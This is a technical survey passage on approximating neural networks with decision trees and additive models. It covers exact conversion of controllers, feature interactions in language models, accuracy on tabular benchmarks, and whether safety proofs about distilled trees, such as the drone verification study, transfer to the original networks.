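These results are good evidence that networks trained on small trees can encode the steps linearly. Because the training labels came from a small tree, the results don't show that networks trained on other tasks compute small trees. Boix-Adserà cautions that networks "can and do learn functions that are not given by small decision trees", and is looking into other kinds of simple model for those cases. A failed recovery would also be hard to interpret, because it might mean either that no small tree exists or that the network computes one but encodes its steps in some other way.

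### Exact conversion of small controllers

A decision tree with linear tests can exactly reproduce any ReLU network that chooses from a fixed list of actions. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) constructs such a tree directly from the network's weights. The tree tests whether each hidden unit's input is positive, one unit at a time, starting with the first layer. Given the results of the earlier tests, the next unit's input is a weighted sum of the network's original inputs, so every test is linear. The program skips a test if the earlier results leave only one possible outcome. After the hidden units, the remaining tests compare the scores of the actions.

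The paper's smallest example is a network with one hidden unit and three actions. The network chooses action 3 when $x_1$ is above 0.001 and action 1 otherwise, so a tree could reproduce it with a single test. The converted tree uses two tests, first whether $x_1$ is above 0 and, if so, whether it is above 0.001. Two of its three leaves hold action 1. An exact conversion therefore does not necessarily produce the smallest tree.

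Chang and colleagues also prove a limit on the size. For a network with $d$ inputs, $A$ actions and $w_l$ units in hidden layer $l$, the tree has at most this many leaves:

$$2^{A-1}\prod_l\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{w_l}{k}$$

If the number of inputs and layers stays fixed, this limit grows only polynomially as the layers get wider. But the exponent is roughly the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers, so the limit is useful mainly for networks with few inputs. The table gives the limit for three of the controllers in the experiments and for a small image classifier.

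| Network | Inputs | Hidden layers | Limit on the number of leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 8 units | 326 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 8 and 8 units | 53,138 |
| Mountain car | 2 | 32 and 32 units | 1.1 million |
| Images of 28 by 28 pixels, 10 classes | 784 | 100 units | $6.5\times10^{32}$ |

Without the check for impossible outcomes, a tree for a network with 64 units could have more than $10^{19}$ leaves, because the units can be on or off in $2^{64}$ ways. Chang and colleagues converted every controller they tried in under 60 seconds, so the actual trees for the larger networks were probably well below this limit. The trees grew faster for cart-pole than for mountain car, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The researchers attributed the difference to cart-pole having four inputs instead of two. The check removed a larger share of the possible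 leaves in networks with more layers.

Since the tree and the network choose the same action for every input, engineers can verify the tree and keep using the network. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network for mountain car and up to twice as fast for cart-pole. However, the tree is hard to read because each test combines all the inputs.

### The interactions that language models use

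Parity would be a minor worry if trained networks rarely computed anything like it. Researchers have looked into this by hiding some of the words in a language model's input and recording how its output changes. Let $v(S)$ be the model's score for a particular answer when only the words in $S$ are visible. The interaction between two words $a$ and $b$ is then

$$v(\{a,b\})-v(\{a\})-v(\{b\})+v(\emptyset)$$

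*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "He is a green hand", where "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner. The formula for the interaction among a set of words alternates plus and minus signs. Whichever words are hidden, the interactions among the visible words add up exactly to the model's score. This is true of any function, including parity, so it isn't evidence about networks in particular.

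In experiments, most of the interactions are close to zero. Qin and colleagues found that the strongest 3% to 5% were enough to approximate a model's scores closely for all the ways of hiding words. That can still be a large number of interactions. One of their multiple-choice questions has 13 words and 16,384 possible interactions, so 3% to 5% would be roughly 490 to 820. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in several models, using 20 inputs for each.

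*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) finds it in 12 combinations of model and dataset and offers a theoretical explanation. But the explanation assumes that interactions above a certain order have no effect. This rules out high-order parity from the start, so the theory cannot explain why networks would avoid it.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the interactions that do matter involve fewer than five features. One example is a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading *away* from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini got this wrong 92.1% of the time. SPEX traced part of the error to an interaction among four words in the prompt, which were the two occurrences of "trolley" plus "pulling" and "lever". This suggests that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle.

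However, Kang and colleagues set SPEX to look for interactions of up to about five features, so it could easily miss larger ones. If those were important, the interactions it found would predict the model's outputs badly. Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task until its predictions accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the outputs. Larger interactions can therefore explain only a limited part of that variation, at least on those two tasks.

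Butler and colleagues also found that nearly every strong interaction could be built up one feature at a time from other strong ones. When three words interacted strongly, on average more than 80% of the pairs among them were also among the strongest interactions, and larger sets showed the same pattern. ProxySPEX relies on greedy tree-building, which can find this kind of structure. The program hides random sets of words, records the model's outputs, fits gradient-boosted trees to them and extracts the interactions from the trees. It needed about a tenth as many runs of the language model as SPEX to predict the outputs equally well, and around 200 terms were enough to keep that accuracy.

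Boosted trees did poorly on an artificial function made of ten random five-feature interactions and no simpler ones, as the theory of greedy trees would suggest.

So language models seem easier to approximate with trees than parity is, but this is still far from replacing a language model with a readable tree. ProxySPEX uses 500, 1,000 or 5,000 boosted trees and fits a new set for every input. A test in one of these trees might check whether the 17th word of a particular film review is visible, and that test would be meaningless for another review.

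A small change to a prompt can be enough that the fitted model no longer matches the network. Qin and colleagues compared prompts that differed only trivially, as in "Answers" and "ANSWERS". When the change altered the network's answer, about half of the strong interactions switched between supporting and opposing the correct answer, and only 2.7% to 6.8% stayed about the same. Most were unstable even when the answer did not change. Interactions among few words were more stable than those among many, and larger networks were less sensitive than smaller ones.

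A function with simple interactions can also require a large tree. For example, an additive model can compute a majority vote among 21 yes-or-no features by counting the yeses and comparing the total with 10.5, with no interactions in the score. If an input has exactly 11 yeses, changing any one of them would change the result, so a tree has to test all 11 before it can answer. Two different inputs with 11 yeses cannot share a leaf, since each lacks at least one of the other's yeses. There are 352,716 such inputs, and by the same argument another 352,716 with exactly 11 noes, so an exact tree needs at least 705,432 leaves. For functions like this, an additive model, or one of Refaeli and colleagues' any-order versions, is a much better simple model than a tree.

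The amount of interaction also depends on the features. A sparse autoencoder describes a language model's internal activity using a large set of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares these features with arbitrary rotations of the same activity. The effects of the learned features came closer to adding up, but the features still interacted, and models that included pairs of features ranked new combinations better in all 18 settings. Better features might therefore make a tree smaller, as counting the ones in the input does for parity, but someone would then have to check the network that computes the features.

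### Settling the question for a given network

The simplest way to show that a small tree is enough is to build one and measure its performance, as Bastani and colleagues did for Atari Pong. Failing to find a small tree is much weaker evidence that none exists, because a greedy algorithm can miss one.

For networks with yes-or-no features, a test that takes little computation can show that an *exact* tree must be large. The test runs the network on a random input $x$, flips the features one at a time, and counts the number of flips, $s(x)$, that change the answer. The path that $x$ follows through the tree has to test all of the features whose flips change the answer, so its leaf covers at most a fraction $2^{-s(x)}$ of all inputs. The tree therefore has at least as many leaves as the average of $2^{s(x)}$ over all inputs. If 15 flips change the answer on a typical input, the tree needs around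 32,000 leaves or more.

For 20-bit parity this method gives the exact minimum, because flipping any bit changes the result. For the 21-feature majority vote it gives only about 690, roughly a thousandth of the true minimum. So although a high figure rules out a small exact tree, such a tree may not exist even when the figure is low.

Approximate trees are harder to rule out. When the data has few features and the trees have few levels, a program such as Heile and colleagues' PRAXIS can search for nearly all the good small trees on a dataset. If it finds none that agree closely with the network, there probably are none. For a ReLU controller with a handful of inputs, engineers can build the exact tree with linear tests, merge neighbouring leaves that hold the same action and count the remaining leaves. Neither method is practical for a network that reads images or long texts.

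All of these checks assume that the tree must copy the network's answers. A tree that replaces a control network can choose different actions and still achieve a high return, so the size it needs depends on how much return the engineers are willing to give up.

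## How much accuracy is lost when the simple model takes over

The loss in accuracy depends on the data and on which simple model replaces the network: a single readable tree, an additive model with a few pairs of features, or an ensemble of hundreds of trees. On some credit data, an additive model with feature pairs loses almost no accuracy. On small photographs, a single tree can be 40 percentage points less accurate than a network.

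### Why results for ensembles don't carry over to one tree

For years, the best argument for trees came from their performance on tabular data, which has one row per case and one column per feature. In 2022, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux published *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* But the models that performed best in their comparison were random forests and boosted trees, and a single tree can be far less accurate than either.

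Panton, Leech and Aitchison (2023), in *Decision trees compensate for model misspecification*, use an artificial dataset that shows the difference between one tree and a sum of trees. Each row records ten coin flips, and the target is the number of heads plus random noise. Ten trees with two leaves each can represent the count exactly, because each tree adds one if its coin came up heads. A single tree would need 1,024 leaves, one for every combination of flips, and the dataset has only 1,000 rows. A tree with 32 leaves tests at most five coins per row on average, so it misses at least half of the variation the coins cause.

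Recent measurements of single decision trees on tabular data are hard to find. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets hand-picked from 1,053, but none of the models is a single decision tree. The two trees that Craven and Shavlik extracted in 1995 were each about three percentage points less accurate than the networks they came from, but the datasets were small and the networks old. The most accurate readable model in *TabArena* is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that includes interactions between selected pairs of features.

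### How an explainable boosting machine is fitted

An EBM has the form

$$g(\hat y)=c+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{(i,j)\in P} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

where $\hat y$ is the prediction and $P$ is a short list of pairs. For numerical targets $g$ usually leaves $\hat y$ unchanged, and for yes-or-no targets it converts a probability into log-odds. Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and two colleagues published the method for choosing the pairs in 2013. The program works as follows:

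1. Divide the range of each feature into bins.
2. Fit a very small tree to the remaining errors using only the first feature, shrink its output to a small fraction, and add it to $f_1$. Do the same for each of the other features, then go round again, often thousands of times.
3. Freeze these functions. For every pair of features, cut each feature once to make four quadrants, and measure how much of the remaining error a separate constant in each quadrant would remove.
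4. Keep the best pairs and fit their functions with small trees that use only those two features.
5. Add up all the trees for each feature and for each pair.

The last step makes the model readable. Trees that use the same single feature add up to one step function, so thousands of trees can be drawn as one graph per feature and one heat map per pair of features.

Step 3 also detects exclusive-or, which greedy trees tend to miss. The four quadrants have averages of 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the right pair of features removes all the error. Even with 501 features, there are only 125,250 pairs to check. The method still fails on three-bit parity, because no pair removes any of the error.

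### Measured losses on tables

TabArena ranks models by Elo, the chess rating system. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000, and a lead of 400 points means a model should win on ten datasets for every one it loses. In 2025, after tuning, the neural network RealMLP scored 1,569, LightGBM (a program for boosted trees) 1,532, the EBM 1,292 and a linear model 919. RealMLP's lead of 277 points over the EBM means it should win on about 83% of datasets.

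Ratings depend on how often a model wins, not by how much, so Erickson and colleagues also compare each model's error with the lowest error on each dataset. On average, the lowest error was 14.4% lower than the EBM's, 6.4% lower than RealMLP's and 30.6% lower than the linear model's. The table shows how much this varies between datasets. The first four rows give the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. The last three give the root-mean-square error, for which lower is better.

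| Dataset | Linear model | EBM | Boosted trees (LightGBM) | Neural network (RealMLP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default (Give Me Some Credit) | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.866 |
| Home-equity credit (HELOC) | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.800 |
| Customers who leave | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.920 | 0.927 |
| Drivers who accept a coupon | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.845 | 0.849 |
| Health insurance expenses | 6,085 | 4,499 | 4,512 | 4,535 |
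| Diamond prices | 1,144 | 612 | 519 | 514 |
| Noise from an aircraft wing section | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.11 |

On the two credit datasets and on insurance expenses, an organisation could use the EBM and lose practically no accuracy. On wing noise, the EBM's error is about 75% larger than RealMLP's, even though the dataset has only five features.

This partly fits Rudin's argument that simple models are about as accurate as complex ones when the outcome is noisy. Whether a borrower defaults depends partly on chance, while the sound a wing section makes follows from its shape and the airflow. But whether a driver accepts a coupon must also depend partly on chance, and there the EBM is much less accurate than the complex model.

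Each result in the table comes from a weighted combination of models with different settings. For a numerical target, a combination of EBMs is still an additive model with pairwise terms, though it may have more of those terms to read. With default settings, the EBM's rating was 1,202.

The most accurate models on tables have since become harder to interpret. A tabular foundation model is a large network trained once, usually on artificial tables. It predicts the missing labels in a new table by taking in the labelled and unlabelled rows together, without further training. In 2025, TabPFNv2 could handle only 10,000 training rows, but it led on the 33 TabArena datasets within its limits. *TabPFN-3* (Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues, 2026) raised the limit to a million rows and beat every tuned ensemble in a single pass.

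*TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that by September 2026, every method in TabArena's top ten was either a tabular foundation model or an automated system that tunes and combines many models. The model in that report has 220 million weights. In the 99-entry ranking published in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), it had a rating of 1,859 at the end of October, compared with 1,626 for TabPFN-3. On a separate benchmark of 189 classification tasks, the newest foundation models beat boosted trees and tuned networks about 83% of the time, according to mindfulmodeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*.

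Foundation models are less dominant when they have to predict later events or cases from an unfamiliar group, such as a new hospital. Tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks still lead on such data and on very large tables, so the best models there are also black boxes.

Better black boxes don't necessarily make the EBM a worse choice, though. On HELOC, TabPFNv2 reached an AUC of 0.801, only 0.002 higher than the EBM's. If the features contain no more information about who will default, a larger network can't predict defaults any better.

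### Why deeper trees can win without interactions

Panton and colleagues doubt that the advantage of boosted trees over an additive model means the data contain complicated interactions. Winners of prediction contests often use trees with ten levels, which would suggest interactions among about ten features, but such interactions are very hard to estimate. Even with two features, estimating an interaction half as large as the main effect takes 16 times as much data as estimating the main effect with the same relative precision.

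They suggest that deep trees often compensate for some other mistake in the model, called misspecification, and construct five scenarios with artificial data. In four, they train one-level boosted trees, which form an additive model, and three-level boosted trees. The fifth is a worked example about gem prices.

| What is wrong with the shallow model | Average error, one level | Average error, three levels | Remedy |
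|---|---|---|---|
| Too little training | 1.09 | 0.85 | Train longer or faster |
| It adds effects that really multiply | – | – | Model the logarithm |
| The target is a total of several processes | 2.94 | 1.96 | Add several small models |
| The rows come from two unlabelled groups | 1.17 | 1.14 | Fit a model for each group |
| Relevant features are missing | 7.41 | 7.04 | Collect more features |

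The ten-coin dataset illustrates the first row. If each new tree corrects only 5% of the remaining error, three-level trees do better because they learn more per round. With the best learning rate for each depth, one-level trees do better, with an error of 0.79 compared with 0.82 for three-level trees, and 0.79 is about as low as the noise allows. An engineer who varied only the depth would wrongly conclude that the data contain interactions.

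In the gem example, a small red stone costs \$100, a large red one \$300, a small blue one \$200 and a large blue one \$600. An additive model of the price needs an interaction term that adds \$200 for stones that are both large and blue. An additive model of the logarithm of the price doesn't need this term, because being blue always doubles the price and being large always triples it.

As an example of totals, Panton and colleagues imagine a zoo that records how many injuries each lion causes but doesn't distinguish bites from scratches. In their artificial version, four coins double or halve the expected counts of three hidden processes. A sum of three multiplicative models, with 15 numbers in total, matched the three-level trees. With eight coins, a sum with 27 numbers narrowly beat the best boosted trees of any depth, with an average error of 2.74 compared with 2.77. One-level trees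 had an average error of 11.67.

The two-group scenario is similar, except that each row belongs to one of two hidden groups, such as honest or fraudulent insurance customers. For missing features, Panton and colleagues assume that the hidden features are correlated with the visible ones. But their printed formulas make all the coins independent, and extra depth shouldn't help if they are, so the experiment probably used a correlation that the formulas leave out.

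How much of this counts as "no interactions" is debatable. Panton and colleagues concede that the lion example has interactions in some sense. It clearly does under the definition used for exclusive-or, because neither the total nor its logarithm is a sum of single-feature functions. The example shows that some interactions have a much shorter description than a set of deep trees, which is still useful to someone who wants a small model to check.

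The scenarios prove that these effects can occur, but they don't show how often, because Panton and colleagues report no results on real data. TabArena's diamond prices would be a good test case. The EBM's error there is 19% higher than RealMLP's, but if size and quality have multiplicative effects on price, training the EBM on the logarithm of price might narrow that gap. Taking the logarithm looks less promising for wing noise, which is already measured in decibels, a logarithmic scale.

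### Images and text

Unlike most columns in a table, such as income or speed, a single pixel means nothing on its own. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and a tree with 20 levels tests no more than 20 of them for any one picture. Moving the object slightly to one side can change the result of every test, so the tree would have to learn the same object again in each position.

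A single word carries more meaning than a single pixel, but word order also matters. "The food was good, not bad" and "the food was bad, not good" contain the same words, so a tree that tests only which words are present must send both reviews to the same leaf. Testing for words at particular positions leads to the same problem as with pixels, because adding one word at the beginning shifts all the rest.

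Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *Making decision trees accurate again*, put the gap between ordinary trees and networks at up to 40 percentage points, on a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. Their own method, the neural-backed decision tree, leaves the pixels to a network and builds a tree on the features that the network has learned. It works in four steps:

1. Take a trained network. Its last layer has one list of weights for each class, such as "cat" or "truck".
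2. Group the classes whose weights are most alike, then group the groups, until they form a single tree.
3. Train the network further, penalising it whenever it sends an image down the wrong branch.
4. To classify a new image, run every layer except the last, then work down the tree, choosing at each node the branch whose weights best match the image's features.

In 2020, these trees came within one percentage point of the original networks' accuracy on three datasets of small images. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of ordinary photographs, they reached 75.30% accuracy, within two points of the network and about 14 points above the best earlier tree-based method. Wan and colleagues tested only images, so these results don't cover text.

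The tree does add some information. One tree routed a picture of a zebra, an animal that was not in its training data, through "animal" and then "hoofed animal". But the groups don't always make sense. A tree built from a less accurate network put cats, frogs and aeroplanes in the same branch. Wan and colleagues named the nodes after building the trees, using WordNet, a database of word meanings, and on ImageNet they could name only some of them.

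For verification, the more serious problem is that each test still depends on nearly the whole network. A node might separate animals from vehicles, but it does so using a weighted sum of features that millions of other weights produce. Wan and colleagues also point out that a tree with one root and a leaf for every class is exactly equivalent to a network's last layer. By that standard, every image classifier is already a decision tree with no loss of accuracy, so high accuracy can't show that such a tree has replaced any part of the network.

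### Training a control tree directly

Control tasks usually provide meaningful features, such as positions and speeds, and VIPER kept the loss in half-cheetah small, but only with a very large tree. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) wanted trees that a person could read. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, they argue that distillation wastes effort because training improves one policy and engineers then deploy another. A tree fitted afterwards must reproduce the network's behaviour with a few dozen leaves, even if a different strategy would suit a small tree better.

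Their method, SYMPOL, trains the tree itself by trial and error. The difficulty is that networks learn by gradients, which measure how the score would change if a weight changed slightly. A slight change to a tree's threshold usually changes nothing at all. SYMPOL writes each test as

$$\operatorname{round}\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-\tau)}}\right)$$

where $x$ is the value of the feature and $\tau$ is the threshold. If the distance is 31 and the threshold is 30, the fraction is 0.73, which rounds to 1, so the answer is "above". When the policy acts, it uses the rounded value, exactly as an ordinary tree would. When SYMPOL calculates gradients, it ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the smooth curve, which shows which way to move the threshold. Each node also keeps a score for every feature and tests the one with the highest score, so training can switch a node from distance to speed.

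A change near the top of a tree can affect every decision below it, which makes training unstable. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience between updates as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount. A neural network estimates future rewards during training, but the finished policy doesn't use it. The training algorithm is otherwise the same as for a neural network policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) also emphasises this advantage. Saulières's survey counts ten works that learn tree policies directly and 17 that distil them.

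Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with a network and with trees distilled from networks by a simpler method related to VIPER. In a separate test, VIPER did about as well as this method when the trees had to be small. The table gives average returns over five training runs with five episodes each. Higher is better, including for negative numbers.

| Task | Network | SYMPOL | Distilled tree, up to 5 levels | Distilled tree, up to 8 levels |
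|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 446 | 476 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | −72 | −80 | −97 | −75 |
| Mountain car | 95 | 94 | 97 | 96 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −1,251 | −854 |
| Lunar lander | 241 | −57 | −197 | −150 |

SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes, compared with 60 and 292 for the two kinds of distilled tree. The distilled trees underperformed in cart-pole even though a small tree can solve the task, so the problem is how they were trained. Direct training helped most in Pendulum.

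To measure what distillation loses, the researchers took the difference in return between the trained policy and the deployed one, and divided it by the typical spread of the returns. By convention, a result above 0.8 is large. The loss was 3.4 for distilled trees with five levels and 2.5 for those with eight. It was almost zero for SYMPOL, because SYMPOL trains and deploys the same tree.

Training a tree directly still doesn't remove its limits. In lunar lander, no tree came close to the return of 200 that counts as success. Marton and colleagues acknowledge that trees may not suit tasks governed by physical relationships, which is consistent with the difficulty of representing slanted boundaries with single-feature tests. But slanted tests may not be enough, since soft trees, which combine several features in every test and are hard to read, scored −124.

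Trees did better in grid worlds, where the features are categories such as "wall" or "lava". In a task where the agent must find a gap in a wall of lava, SYMPOL's average return was 0.953, compared with 0.760 for the network and 0.458 for the smaller distilled tree.

### Whether accuracy and interpretability conflict

Rudin called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. TabArena's results support this on some datasets but not in general. The EBM matches much larger models on home-equity credit but does much worse than they do on wing noise, even though both datasets are tables with meaningful columns. These results are less of a problem for her proposed policy, which bars black boxes only where an interpretable model performs equally well, because it requires comparing the models in each case.

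The most accurate readable model on tabular data is an additive model, not a decision tree. An organisation that relies on these results would have to check the additive model's graphs and heat maps, and couldn't assume that a small tree would be as accurate.

A readable model can also have benefits that don't show up in its score. In one grid world, SYMPOL and the network both reached the goal reliably. Marton and colleagues read SYMPOL's tree and saw that it had never learned to look for the goal. It followed the wall and avoided lava, which worked only because the goal was always in the same corner. When they moved the goal and the lava, the tree got stuck, and so did the unreadable policies. They then retrained SYMPOL with the goal and lava in random positions, and the new tree learned to recognise the goal and walk to it.

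## Whether a proof about the tree holds for the network

When engineers deploy a network but verify a tree in its place, the proof holds for the network only if the network also satisfies the safety property on every input where the two disagree. Fidelity measures average agreement, so it doesn't show whether those disagreements affect the property.

The average also depends on which inputs engineers count. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines fidelity relative to a chosen distribution of inputs, which can differ from the one used to produce the simple model. A tree for the emergency brake might agree with its network on 99.9% of ordinary motorway driving but on only half of the cases where a pedestrian steps into the road, and both figures would be correct measurements of its fidelity.

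Average agreement between a simple model and a deep model is enough to support claims about the deep model's average behavior. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes how to certify a deep model using a simple model with a guaranteed error rate. If the simple model is wrong on at most 5% of inputs and the two models disagree on at most 2%, the deep model is wrong on at most 7%. That is useful for a spam filter, but it doesn't limit what the deep model does on any particular input.

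### The arithmetic of 97.9% fidelity

In control, small disagreements add up because each action affects the next state. Suppose a tree and a network start from the same state and choose different actions in 2.1% of the states that the network visits. They pass through the same states until they first disagree, so an episode without any disagreement has the same outcome for both.

The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their individual chances. Over $H$ steps with a disagreement rate of $\varepsilon$, the chance of any disagreement is therefore at most $H\varepsilon$. This gives a limit on the probability of an accident:

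$$p_{\text{network}}\le p_{\text{tree}}+H\varepsilon$$

| Steps | Limit on the chance of any disagreement | Chance if disagreements are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 19.1% |
| 50 | none (the sum is 105%) | 65.4% |
| 200 | none (the sum is 420%) | 98.6% |

In practice, disagreements probably come in runs, so some episodes will have several and others none. The formula doesn't account for this, so the chance of at least one disagreement in 200 steps may be well below 98.6%.

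Suppose the tree has a 0.3% chance of a collision per episode and the network is allowed at most 1%. That leaves 0.7 percentage points for disagreements between the two models over the 200 steps of an episode, so they may disagree on only 0.0035% of decisions, or about one in 29,000. To establish this fidelity with 95% confidence by random testing, engineers would need about 86,000 independent test decisions without a single disagreement.

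### Why many disagreements do no harm

The formula counts every disagreement between the tree and the network as an accident, but most don't lead to one. For example, a drone whose target is above it and to the right can go up first or right first. If nothing is nearby, both routes are safe, but a tree that chooses a different route from the network loses fidelity at every step where their actions differ. VIPER gives such states little weight for the same reason.

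Rare disagreements can also be serious. The toy Pong tree, for example, missed the ball from a starting state where the network did not. So a counterexample for a tree may not be one for the network, but an engineer can quickly check by running the network from the same state. A stand-in that is too inaccurate for proofs can therefore still be a good source of test cases.

### Drone policies as decision trees

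*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) is the most direct recent attempt to apply proofs about trees to networks. The networks control simulated drones that search for three fixed targets on a 20-by-20 grid. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves one cell, and it sends nearby drones one of 128 messages. An episode lasts up to 200 steps, and the main experiments use five drones.

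The researchers recorded 100,000 decisions and fitted a tree to each drone's policy with CART. Using the 14 numbers that the network receives about its own surroundings, the trees reached a fidelity of only 78.2%. The researchers then added 50 designed features in three groups. Features such as the distances to targets and neighbours raised fidelity to 89.4%, those describing the messages then raised it to 94.7%, and those describing progress on the task raised it to 97.9%. The trees had 15 levels and about 1,800 internal nodes.

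The researchers then translated the trees for PRISM, a model checker for systems that involve chance. It computes the probability of an event from all the states a model can reach. Every test in a tree had to use whole numbers, so they rewrote "distance at most 3.5" as "squared distance at most 12". To represent the tree's errors, they measured each leaf's purity, the share of test examples at that leaf where the network took the tree's action. The PRISM model takes the tree's action with that probability and a random alternative otherwise.

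Farooq and Iqbal modelled each pair of drones separately because a model of all five would have been too large. They then added up the ten collision probabilities, and the sum can't underestimate the team's risk if the ten figures are right. In each model, the other drones follow statistics from 1,000 simulated episodes.

The model satisfied 16 of the 18 properties, including all five safety properties. The researchers then simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes and reported results for six properties.

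| Property | Requirement | PRISM model | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two drones collide | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep their distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Drones become deadlocked | at most 2% | 0.8% | not reported |
| Drones stay in communication range | at least 90% | 94.3% | not reported |
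| Drones capture at least one target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Drones coordinate a capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
| Drones capture all three targets | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

For the three safety properties they simulated, the model and the networks differ by at most 0.6 percentage points. The networks did slightly better than the model on all six properties, and both fell short of the requirement for capturing all three targets. (The researchers also report a task success rate of 73.8% for these networks, without explaining how it fits with capturing all the targets in 48.2% of episodes.)

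### What the drone result rests on

The evidence that the networks are safe comes from the simulation. A collision rate of 0.2% in 10,000 episodes means about 20 collisions, which is enough to conclude, without using the tree, that the true rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Farooq and Iqbal accept that the transfer is empirical. They state the $H\varepsilon$ formula and call it vacuous for their drones, since it limits the collision probability to 4.2 and no probability can exceed 1. The limit is even weaker for five drones, because a disagreement between the tree and the network on any one drone can change what happens to the team.

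They attribute the close match on safety to where the disagreements occur. Only 7% occur when another drone is within two cells, while 68% occur in crowded areas with at least three drones in communication range. This is moderately reassuring, because if five drones were scattered at random, each would have another within two cells about 11% of the time, so the trees don't seem unusually error-prone at close range. But the researchers don't report how often the drones were actually that close. Even counting only the close-range disagreements, $H\varepsilon$ is about 29% per drone, and a disagreement further away can still put a drone on a collision course.

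The model of leaf errors is also weak, and the researchers say they do not claim that it is conservative. It treats errors as random, but a network's departures from the tree are probably systematic. Suppose a leaf covers 100 situations and the network steers the drone towards a neighbour in six of them. The model gives the drone a 6% chance of taking a random alternative action in each of the 100 situations, and that action will often be harmless. In the six dangerous situations, the real drone would fly towards its neighbour every time. The purities are also rough estimates, since 20,000 test examples spread over 1,801 leaves average only 11 per leaf.

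Farooq and Iqbal also make an arithmetic mistake when they write that calibration error leaves the collision probability for seven drones well below the 1% limit. They allow a worst-case error of 0.08 percentage points for each of the 21 pairs. This totals 1.68 points, which exceeds the limit by itself, and adding their estimate of 0.41% gives 2.09%. Five drones have ten pairs, and adding 0.8 points to 0.3% also gives more than 1%.

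The true error may be much smaller. The 0.08 comes from a test in which halving the calibration data changed the collision estimate by that amount, apparently for the whole team. If so, applying it to every pair would count it many times. The estimates for individual pairs are 0.008% to 0.042%, so an error of 0.08 would be larger than any of them. But one test with half the data doesn't establish a worst case. The researchers propose replacing the estimated probabilities with 99% confidence intervals, which they expect would raise the collision figure to about 0.8%, but they have not done this yet.

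All these probabilities are averages over random starting positions. The researchers note that drones starting in a cluster or near the boundary could be less safe. The Toy Pong proof was stronger because it covered every permitted start, but it applied only to the tree.

### Whether anyone could read these trees

At 50 tests to a page, one drone's tree would fill 36 pages, and the trees for five drones would fill 180. A reader can follow a single decision because no path has more than 15 tests. But to work out what a drone might do near a neighbour, the reader must find every path that applies, and these may be scattered throughout the tree. Limiting the tree to ten levels made it smaller but lowered its fidelity to 91.2%.

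Farooq and Iqbal leave the full trees for software to verify. For human auditors, they suggest extracting subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes by tracing the paths to leaves where collisions are likely. Since one path can contain 15 tests, a subtree may cover little more than a single path. It also shows where the tree is likely to collide, so an auditor who reads only the subtree will miss dangerous moves the network makes at leaves where the tree's move is safe.

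### Bounding the largest disagreement

Maximum deviation measures the worst disagreement instead of the average. Wei and colleagues consider using it in two stages. Let $f$ be the network, $\hat f$ the tree that imitates it and $f_0$ a reference model that experts already consider safe. If $D$ behaves like a distance, then

$$\max_{x\in C} D(f,f_0)\le \max_{x\in C} D(f,\hat f)+\max_{x\in C} D(\hat f,f_0)$$

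The last term is easy to compute if the reference is also a tree, because even two trees with 1,801 leaves each have only about 3.2 million pairs of leaves to compare. The term for the network and its imitation is harder. In 2022, Wei and colleagues knew of no explanation method that guaranteed a limit on it, and they warned that finding one might be no easier than comparing the network with the reference directly.

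Checking whether two models are equivalent quickly gets harder as the models become more complex. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that a program can do this for two trees in polynomial time, but that doing it for a tree and a tree ensemble is already NP-hard. Tools can still succeed on particular cases. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) presents a method that bounds the difference between two networks over a whole set of inputs, and the taxiing benchmark in VNN-COMP compared a network with linear formulas.

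A model's large deviation from a tree can be justified, but it still weakens a proof that uses the tree as a stand-in for the model. Wei and colleagues compared an explainable boosting machine with a tree for mortgage approvals. One of the largest gaps was at a leaf where the tree gave every applicant a 65% chance of approval. The boosting machine gave much lower chances to applicants with low incomes and large loans relative to the property's value, which an expert might well prefer.

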